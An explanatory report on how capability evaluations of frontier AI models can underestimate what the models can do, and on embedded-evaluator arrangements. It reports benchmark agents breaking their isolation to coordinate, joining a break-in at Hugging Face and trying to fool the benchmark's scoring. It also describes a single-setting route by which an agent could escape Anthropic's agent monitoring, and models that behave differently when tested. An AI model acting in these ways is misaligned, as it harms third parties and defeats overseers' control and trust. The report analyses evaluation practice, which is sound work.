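P(kC) = P_e(C)

If a model with a new scaffold scores as well as a plain model trained with ten times the compute, the scaffold has a gain of 10. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. UK AISI's protocol gives a similar range of 5 to 20, but 20 was not the upper limit in the survey.

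The multiple k depends on how much training compute helps with the task as well as on how good the technique is. Suppose a tool adds 4 points on a benchmark. If each doubling of training compute adds 2 points, the tool is worth two doublings, and k is 4. If each doubling adds only 1 point, the tool is worth four doublings, and k is 16. A very large k may therefore mean that the technique is powerful, or that more training barely raises the benchmark score. The k values of different techniques also can't simply be multiplied together. Two techniques that each give a fivefold gain may fix the same mistakes, so using both may be worth little more than using one.

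Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running their own experiments. They also compared models with and without a given enhancement, whereas a competent evaluator already uses a scaffold, some tools and a reasonable prompt. Their survey therefore shows roughly how much capability a tester would miss by doing no elicitation. An evaluator who does a fair amount would miss less, as METR's 8-point gain from a year of scaffold work suggests.

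The estimate is more useful for setting a safety margin. METR's conservative bound of March 2024 allowed for a fourfold increase in computing power, and most of the surveyed techniques gave gains equivalent to a larger increase than that on their own benchmarks. The techniques are also cheap. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, or under $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train, which many organisations besides the developer could afford. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that such wide access would make the techniques hard to govern.

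### Factoring RSA-896 with Claude

RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product forms part of a public key. Researchers measure progress on this problem by factoring published challenge numbers. On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis used Anthropic's Claude to factor one of 896 bits (270 decimal digits) and posted the two primes, which anyone can multiply to check the answer (Weis 2026, *RSA-896*).

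Weis works at Anthropic and ran the job on idle graphics processors (GPUs), according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Sixteen days earlier, Eric Lu of the company Cognition had set the previous record, 862 bits, with Cognition's own coding agent, Devin.

Claude's part was mostly engineering. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis used Claude to adapt existing factoring software for GPUs, and that the run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese account of Weis's post, adds that Claude managed the computation across as many as 2,048 GPUs at low priority. Thirty GPU-years in ten days is an average of about 1,100 GPUs running at once, which is consistent with using spare capacity. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the computation would cost a little over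 $500,000.

Neither Weis nor Claude made the underlying method meaningfully faster. *Is RSA broken?*, a website that tracks such records, attributes all of the year's factoring records to faster engineering rather than new mathematics. It estimates that a 2,048-bit key, the size in common use, is about 35 billion times harder to break than RSA-896. But older 1,024-bit keys take only about 30 times as much work as RSA-896, or roughly 900 GPU-years, by the standard estimate of how the method's running time grows with key size. A fleet of 2,048 GPUs running continuously would need a little over five months. Weis concluded that such keys are vulnerable to many organisations with data-centre GPUs.

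The evidence is too thin to show that evaluators missed a dangerous ability. Weis doesn't name the version of Claude in the post, so nobody can match the result to a particular pre-deployment assessment or check whether the weights were the same. The result also depended on the hardware, the existing software and Weis's direction, and the post does not separate their contributions from Claude's. Lu's record with a different agent suggests that several systems had become good enough at this kind of engineering by September, and that people had started to try it.

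No evaluator would spend 30 GPU-years on one test item, but an evaluator could give an agent the same factoring software, ask it to produce a GPU version, and check the result on a much smaller number. That would take little hardware and test the part of the work that Claude did. Benchmarks that test whether models can make software run faster already measure a similar skill. If a model did well on those, its developer had some warning, even if the report never mentioned encryption.

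### The search for an unknown enzyme system

Four days after Weis's result, Anthropic announced a discovery that depended much more on the model's own observations. About 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system that nobody at Anthropic knew of. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

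For the technical paper *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had AI agents survey reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, across 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. They used agents because the programs biologists usually use to search such databases sort sequences by features chosen in advance and miss anything odd that falls outside those features. An expert would notice these oddities but cannot read billions of sequences.

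*Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study. One of the top candidates was a family found in large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme comes with a partner gene and a row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. The repeats are reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial system now the basis of gene editing, but Anthropic did not know what the new system does.

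Using more agents makes a rare observation more likely, just as making more attempts at a single task makes success more likely. If each agent independently had a 0.5% chance of noticing a given oddity, at least one of 950 agents would notice it about 99% of the time. If the agents instead divide the database among them, the advantage is at least as large, because only agents that receive the relevant sequences can notice the oddity. A single agent with a sample of the data would most likely find nothing, and that result would be little evidence of what 950 could do.

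Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how independent the discovery was. The Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and Mestre said the new finding matched that work, according to *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Irish Times. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search, Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*.

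Anthropic's best evidence is the transcripts of the agents' sessions. According to Yoon and colleagues, these show Claude finding the family by reading its DNA directly and recognising the unusual repeats. That supports Anthropic's account of the last step. But the researchers chose reverse transcriptases as the test case themselves, and the transcripts don't settle how much their earlier choices narrowed the search. If Mestre is right about the guidance, the result measures what Claude can do with specialists who know roughly where to look. That is still a real capability, since some users are specialists, but the result is a poor guide to what an amateur could get from the model.

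In another of Anthropic's biology projects, Claude Opus 4.8 and a preview of a Mythos model designed small proteins that attach to a chosen target, and two outside firms made and tested the designs. A long prompt guided the models, which worked inside Claude Science, Anthropic's research workbench, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. An evaluator who gave the same models a one-line request and no tools would be running a quite different test.

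The dispute does not cover the facts needed to judge whether the enzyme search reveals under-elicitation. Yoon and colleagues link the recognition of repeats to internal signals in Claude Mythos 5, the model METR tested in June 2026. METR's tasks then concerned software, so they did not measure the model's ability to search DNA and could not have understated it. Tests for biological danger usually measure a different ability, whether a model could help someone make a weapon. The team behind the search also works on training Claude in biology, so an outsider would need to know whether the agents ran the tested weights or a version with extra training. An outsider would also need a lower score on a similar search from before the release to call this under-elicitation. Without one, the enzyme search is better evidence that ordinary tests leave out large searches by many agents.

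### What groups of agents can do

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity benchmark on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 then joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research carried out over six days at OpenAI.

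The incident happened during testing, so it is not an example of users finding an ability after release. About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran the public GPT-5.6 Sol. If those shares also hold for the 700 agents in the break-in, only about 35 of them ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR judged that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. One reason was that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others.

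The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, doesn't account for cooperation between agents, because it assumes that attempts are independent. If a step requires two agents to cooperate, a lone agent has no chance of completing it, and the formula gives zero for any number of attempts. Running the agent for longer doesn't help either. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol used the ReAct scaffold, in which one agent works on each task, so more days of the same testing would have revealed little about what groups of agents can do. Evaluators would also have to test agents that can communicate with each other, inside a properly contained environment.

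METR could not tell how much the agents' coordination helped them and how much it distracted them, and it did not run the experiments that would show how hard the milestones were for a single agent. The agents never achieved their main aim, a general way to fool the benchmark's scoring, during the period METR examined. METR also had too much material to read by hand, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts. It warned that the model's summaries might exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were.

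The incident is also weak evidence about how much a group of publicly available agents could do. OpenAI had switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's filters against cyber misuse for the benchmark, and METR thought these would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. The incident is still good evidence that testing agents in isolation can miss what they do as a group.

### Open weights and further training

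When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further, including with methods invented after the release. OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of further training before it released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained versions of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this training malicious fine-tuning. OpenAI did not release these versions.

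Even after this training, gpt-oss scored below OpenAI's o3, which the company had placed below its "High" threshold in both areas. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, did not reach "High" in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Wallace and colleagues write that the results contributed to the decision to release.

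A reader might worry that the comparison is only as good as the testing of o3, which METR thought had been too brief in its own case. But the argument needs less than that. In the earlier notation it is

C_test(gpt-oss, after fine-tuning) < C_test(o3) < T

If o3 could have done better than its test showed, that is a problem for the decision about o3, but it does not raise gpt-oss's score. The argument holds only if OpenAI was right that o3's measured scores fell short of "High" and if its fine-tuning of gpt-oss brought out nearly everything that others could.

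The second assumption has fair support, at least for a while. OpenAI used its own training systems, which it calls "field-leading", and few attackers have anything comparable. This is close to Redwood Research's condition that testers should be at least as capable as the people who might misuse the model. OpenAI's testing also went further than the limited fine-tuning that the Financial Times had described in April 2025.

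The assumption becomes less likely to hold as new scaffolds and training methods appear. OpenAI's fine-tuning also covered only two areas, so its results provide little evidence about others.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of its biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them. This is a reasonable way to judge one release, but it can mislead over a series. If each of ten developers publishes a model 2 points better than the last and calls the increase marginal, the best open model ends up 20 points higher. Comparing each model with a fixed threshold would reveal this, but the result depends on how thoroughly each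 developer has tested what its model can do after further training.

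## Rules and access arrangements meant to give evaluators more time

In most of the cases so far, the developer decided how much time outside evaluators had and what they could use. By 2026, several laws and codes called for outside testing, and some developers had begun letting evaluators work inside the company instead of sending them a model shortly before its release.

### Laws, codes and company policies

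The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", which in practice means the most capable ones. A company can show that it complies by signing the Act's code of practice, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, quote the code's requirement that signatories "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". The code binds only its signatories, but the Act's duties apply whether or not a company signs.

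Those duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Riegler and colleagues. Its AI Office can now request information, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, restrict the model's availability. Because the office doesn't have to finish its evaluation in the days before a release, it could correct a low estimate from a rushed test, though perhaps only after people had started using the model.

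Requiring developers to bring in external evaluators helps with under-elicitation only if those evaluators get enough time and staff. External evaluators have had anything from no access before release to more than 20 business days. An external evaluator with four days can miss as much as an in-house team with the same time, and may miss more because the developer's staff already know the model.

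Some US states also have rules. Illinois's SB 315, as Charnock and colleagues describe it, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, the policies that describe how they test models and respond to the results, and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. But an auditor who checks compliance does not necessarily retest the model, and if a framework contains few commitments about elicitation, a company can test its models poorly without violating it.

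Most frontier safety frameworks commit companies to little. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk treatment, which includes comparing test results with thresholds, was 21%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54% overall.

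The raters gave one company 75% for matching its elicitation effort to that of likely attackers, which was a good score by the study's standards. But they scored companies' written frameworks, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its framework requires.

Company promises about outside testing are similarly loose. Charnock and colleagues quote three: Anthropic's policy provides for external evaluations "as appropriate", Google DeepMind uses the same phrase, and OpenAI says it will work with third parties "when available and feasible". A developer that gives an evaluator three days, or skips outside testing for one model, has not clearly broken any of these promises.

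### Publishing results as lower bounds

Better reporting would at least let readers see how limited a test was. Riegler and colleagues propose that developers publish capability results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. For example, a developer would report that a model solves at least 40% of a set of hacking tasks using a named scaffold, 2 million tokens and three attempts per task. Anyone planning to use a better scaffold or 50 million tokens would then know that the developer had not tested the model under those conditions.

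Riegler and colleagues ask a company that serves a model from its own computers to keep watching for abilities its tests missed, since it can see how people use the model. A company that publishes a model's weights gives up that oversight, so they ask it to do the elicitation work beforehand. They acknowledge that their proposal has an awkward consequence, because a developer's inability to say how much more others will get out of a model is a good argument for restricting access to it.

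*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, requires developers to say, at a minimum, whether a result could count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks a dangerous capability. For full credit, they must say which scores would count as evidence either way, and whether they chose those ranges before or after running the test. A developer that chooses the ranges afterwards can set the threshold for a dangerous capability just above the model's score.

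The hardest result to interpret is a test in which nothing dangerous turned up. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has a template for reporting such results. It includes the elicitation procedure, the exact number of independent trials and two rates. One is q_1, the chance that a trial succeeds if the model does have the ability. The other is q_0, the chance that a trial appears to succeed if the model does not, for instance because an automated judge mistakes a refusal for an answer. If n independent trials all fail, the odds that the model has the ability change by a factor of

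((1 − q_1) / (1 − q_0))^n

Suppose a tester initially thinks the model is equally likely to have or lack the ability, and all 50 trials fail. With q_1 at 5% and q_0 at zero, the factor is about 0.08, and the probability that the model has the ability falls from 50% to about 7%. With q_0 at 4%, the factor is about 0.59 and the probability falls only to 37%, which is why the template includes both rates.

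Under the template, evaluators measure q_1 on a positive control, a case where they already know the ability is present. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues could serve as one. But planted abilities are probably easier to recover than natural ones, so such a control may overstate the test's sensitivity. If the true q_1 in the example were 1% instead of 5%, with q_0 at zero, 50 failures would lower the probability only to about 38%.

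Evaluators also need to avoid overcounting trials. Fifty prompts from five attack campaigns are closer to five trials than to fifty if the prompts in each campaign tend to succeed or fail together. With n = 5, the probability in the original example falls only to 44%. A hurried evaluator can easily generate more prompts, but devising a different line of attack takes longer.

Developers could fill in the template with little effort because they already have most of the numbers, but a preliminary review found that public reports leave out much of what it asks for. UK AISI found that even simpler details, such as the token limit, are often missing. Better reports wouldn't give evaluators more time, but they would let readers distinguish a model that failed a thorough test from one that failed a quick one.

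### Testing between releases

Testing only once, just before release, makes a shortage of time worse. The UK's AISI has described testing at intervals over a model's life instead. Evaluators would test again when a model passes the previous best during training, when the developer adds tools or fine-tuning, and when outside research produces better ways to elicit capabilities. The last trigger would catch gains from techniques invented after release.

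In early 2026, METR tried assessing models on a schedule independent of releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with the raw reasoning visible. The companies also answered a detailed questionnaire that METR had designed, according to Charnock and colleagues. The assessment window ran for four weeks, from 16 February to 16 March, though METR spent about three months on the whole exercise. METR reported that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

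An exercise like this can include models that a company never plans to release, but its results go out of date. METR published the report on 19 May, 64 days after the window closed. In the faster of the two trends METR used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the time horizon doubles every 120 days. At that rate, the time horizon of a company's newest models would have grown by a factor of about 1.4 by publication. It would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly assessments and about 8 between annual ones. A company that relies on the last assessment needs a safety margin for this growth as well as for imperfect elicitation. With annual tests, that margin would be so large that few models near a threshold could pass.

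### The case for working inside the company

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer, usually in its offices, with employee-like access to systems, documents and staff. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this arrangement could address several weaknesses in tests of the final checkpoint. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, months before anyone outside tests it. Many risks depend on the company's procedures and monitoring as well as on the model. A model may also recognise an ordinary test and behave differently in it.

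Apollo has an interest in the matter because it would do some of this work, but an earlier METR finding supports the case. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past part of the company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The monitor covered only activity that Anthropic's software labelled as coming from Claude Code. An agent could change the label and avoid monitoring altogether by changing a single setting. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who did not know Anthropic's infrastructure, so outsiders with access only to the model would probably not have found it even with many more weeks.

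Apollo Research also argues that an evaluator working with several developers can build up expertise in how models come to scheme against their developers. A developer understands its own training runs better than an outsider can, but understanding scheming takes different skills. Building those skills up in one place depends on many developers taking part.

Charnock and colleagues, who work at the research institute GovAI and elsewhere, compare three options for how long such assessments should last. A fixed period is easy to plan, but evaluators have to choose its length before they understand the systems, and may run out of time. A flexible period lasts until evaluators have completed agreed tests or reached an agreed level of confidence, which allows them to debug and rerun tests. The third option is for evaluators to be present continuously, like inspectors at American nuclear plants.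 Charnock and colleagues think frontier AI already warrants this, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

METR and Redwood Research ran into the problem with fixed periods when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI in July and August. They had planned to spend two days on site, but the work took six days in all after OpenAI agreed to two more visits to clear up questions from early versions of their report. They still could not query the model involved or access the relevant infrastructure data directly.

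### Anthropic's evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside reviewers "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) says that a METR team had started work on these terms. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what it publishes.

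The lack of a veto is important, but readers may still not see all the evidence. Anthropic's redactions to METR's October assessment showed that evaluators can be free to publish a conclusion but unable to explain why they reached it. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers be allowed to redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and that evaluators say whether the redactions matter to their conclusions.

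Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, or about $400 million a year together. By comparison, METR once budgeted less than $2 million for an entire evaluation.

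*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. METR, by contrast, takes no money from the leading AI companies. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership. The conditions permit payment, provided it does not depend on what the evaluator finds. They also require evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the company. Accenture helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so whether it meets that condition depends on how much other business it does with Anthropic.

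### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September, offering independent evaluators "employee level" access. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each on its own subject.

Apollo Research is sending six people to work with OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' control, whether strong tests can bring out such behaviour, whether it has happened in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage of the work, OpenAI will provide selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring records, computing power, and time with its researchers.

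METR plans to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. OpenAI limits the work to that run, but METR will set its own priorities within it and can sample checkpoints and run elicitation experiments. The two have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, also on site, to review how well the company's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

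Apollo will publish two reports. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect what readers can check. If Apollo learns something only from talking to employees and can't establish it independently, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so.

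The attestation rule could keep inaccurate remarks out of published findings. It also weakens one of the main advantages of working inside a company, which is that employees may mention problems that appear in no document. The right to disclose a refusal helps, because readers can then tell a question with a reassuring answer from one that OpenAI would not let Apollo answer in public.

Mowshowitz, the blogger who wrote about o1 as thezvi, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the terms clearly fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI promises access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each assessment needs. It says the programme meets its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent evaluators or auditors. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI did not mention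 Altman's stronger pledge. He also thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman had promised.

Developers have ordinary reasons to restrict access. Evaluators inside a company see trade secrets, sometimes by accident, and their notes could end up in court. A narrow project is also easier to agree on and gives both sides a chance to learn. Such limits are reasonable in a first pilot if OpenAI later widens them, as Mowshowitz hopes it will. But an assessor confined to selected models and one training run may have to stop where the agreed access ends, while an employee assessing risk can usually follow a problem from one system to the next.

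Apollo may already face this problem. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), from a minor business news site, reports that OpenAI narrowed the pilot, and that Apollo may be unable to determine whether OpenAI's models can act against users or whether safeguards would catch them. In its announcement, Apollo refers to "scoped rules of access" and stresses its right to explain such limits publicly. If it uses that right, its final reports should show how much the restrictions hindered its testing.

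### Whether the time limit disappears

The new arrangements allow for far more work than the early pilots did. If everyone works full time, the effort compares as follows:

| Assessment | Evaluators | Length | Working days of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | 15 |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | 3 | 6 days | 18 |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | ongoing | about 130 a month |
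| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | 6 | 4 months | about 520 |

Apollo's total is nearly 30 times that of the investigation at OpenAI, though it has to cover four difficult questions.

Evaluators who are already inside a company also lose less time when a new model arrives. If they have d working days with it and spend s of them on accounts, interfaces and repairs to the scaffold, the time left for testing is

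d − s

If an outside team has ten days and spends five on set-up, it has five left for testing. A team that already knows the systems might need only one day for set-up, which would leave nine for testing without delaying the release. METR had a smaller benefit of this kind with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, when its work on an early checkpoint helped it test the final one. With o1, an embedded team could have asked an engineer for the tool format.

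But even a permanent team can't test the final weights until training ends. If a company releases the model five days later, the team has only five days with the version the public will get. To extend that period, the company would have to delay the release or leave a safety margin. The pilots at OpenAI also have end dates. Transluce's six weeks, agreed in advance, are longer than any of METR's windows before a release.

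A more serious limitation is that most of the embedded work isn't meant to measure dangerous capabilities. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with monitoring, security controls and alignment. They leave out ordinary pre-deployment tests because these typically need only remote access to the final checkpoint. Remote access is typically enough to run a test, but good elicitation also takes time and information about the model, and METR lacked both with o1. Embedding evaluators could provide some of both if they, or colleagues they advise, also test capabilities. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture at least includes evaluating models.

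Embedding evaluators in AI companies might leave less effort for pre-deployment tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy research institute IAPS, says that Apollo, METR and the US government's testing centre already lack the time and access for rigorous testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators may have to move staff from pre-deployment evaluations to embedded ones. If METR still has about 35 staff, the six at Anthropic are about a sixth of the organisation, and METR also has to staff the two assessments at OpenAI.

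Under the arrangement at Anthropic, then, METR's main limit is staff rather than calendar time. As with DeepSeek and Qwen, having no deadline helps little if few staff are free. Accenture's money could eventually pay for many more evaluators, and Charnock and colleagues expect growing demand to expand the field, but METR has had more trouble finding suitable people than finding money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still describes outside assessment as a relatively new field.

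Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the separate concern that somebody has to make sure the results are useful now that leading companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. Access may not be enough for that. METR had unusually good access to GPT-5.6 Sol and still could not endorse a time horizon for it, and during the investigation at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research had more transcripts than they could read themselves. In both cases the evaluators needed better tasks or more careful readers, which more access alone would not have provided.

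Anthropic acknowledges that there are no agreed standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the independence of evaluators. Evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to see its problems the way its staff do. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues from outside the company review their findings from time to time.

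Access is still valuable, since METR could not have found the flaw in Anthropic's monitoring without it. But a company could offer generous access while its outside evaluators learn little about what its models can do. A good report would state which version the evaluators tested, how long they worked on it, what they tried, and what they could not check. These facts are more useful for judging under-elicitation than the amount of access the company gave.

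### Whether companies act on what evaluators find

Extra testing time is of limited use if the results have little effect on what developers do. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions about developing AI.

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026), by Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh and colleagues, examined how much influence such findings have had so far. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. The researchers classified 211 of them as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer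 that might pose a credible danger by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the researchers' criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate response publicly documented by the company. A response counted only if it was a step such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and the company explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 findings, or about 19%, and only one of those cases led to binding action.

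The 86% is not the share of warnings that companies ignored, because a company may fix a problem quietly or without crediting the evaluator, and may have good security reasons not to describe the repair. The researchers also had to judge which findings were serious and which responses were proportionate. Still, if companies usually acted on outside findings and were willing to say so, a search of this size should have found more than 25 documented responses to 179 significant findings.

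Embedded evaluators are well placed to solve the attribution problem because they can see whether a company changed anything after a finding and test whether the repair works. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt and report on their progress. They also want serious unresolved concerns to go to the board. Casper and colleagues call for formal procedures for responding to findings and checking repairs, modelled on the oversight of industries such as food, drugs and finance.
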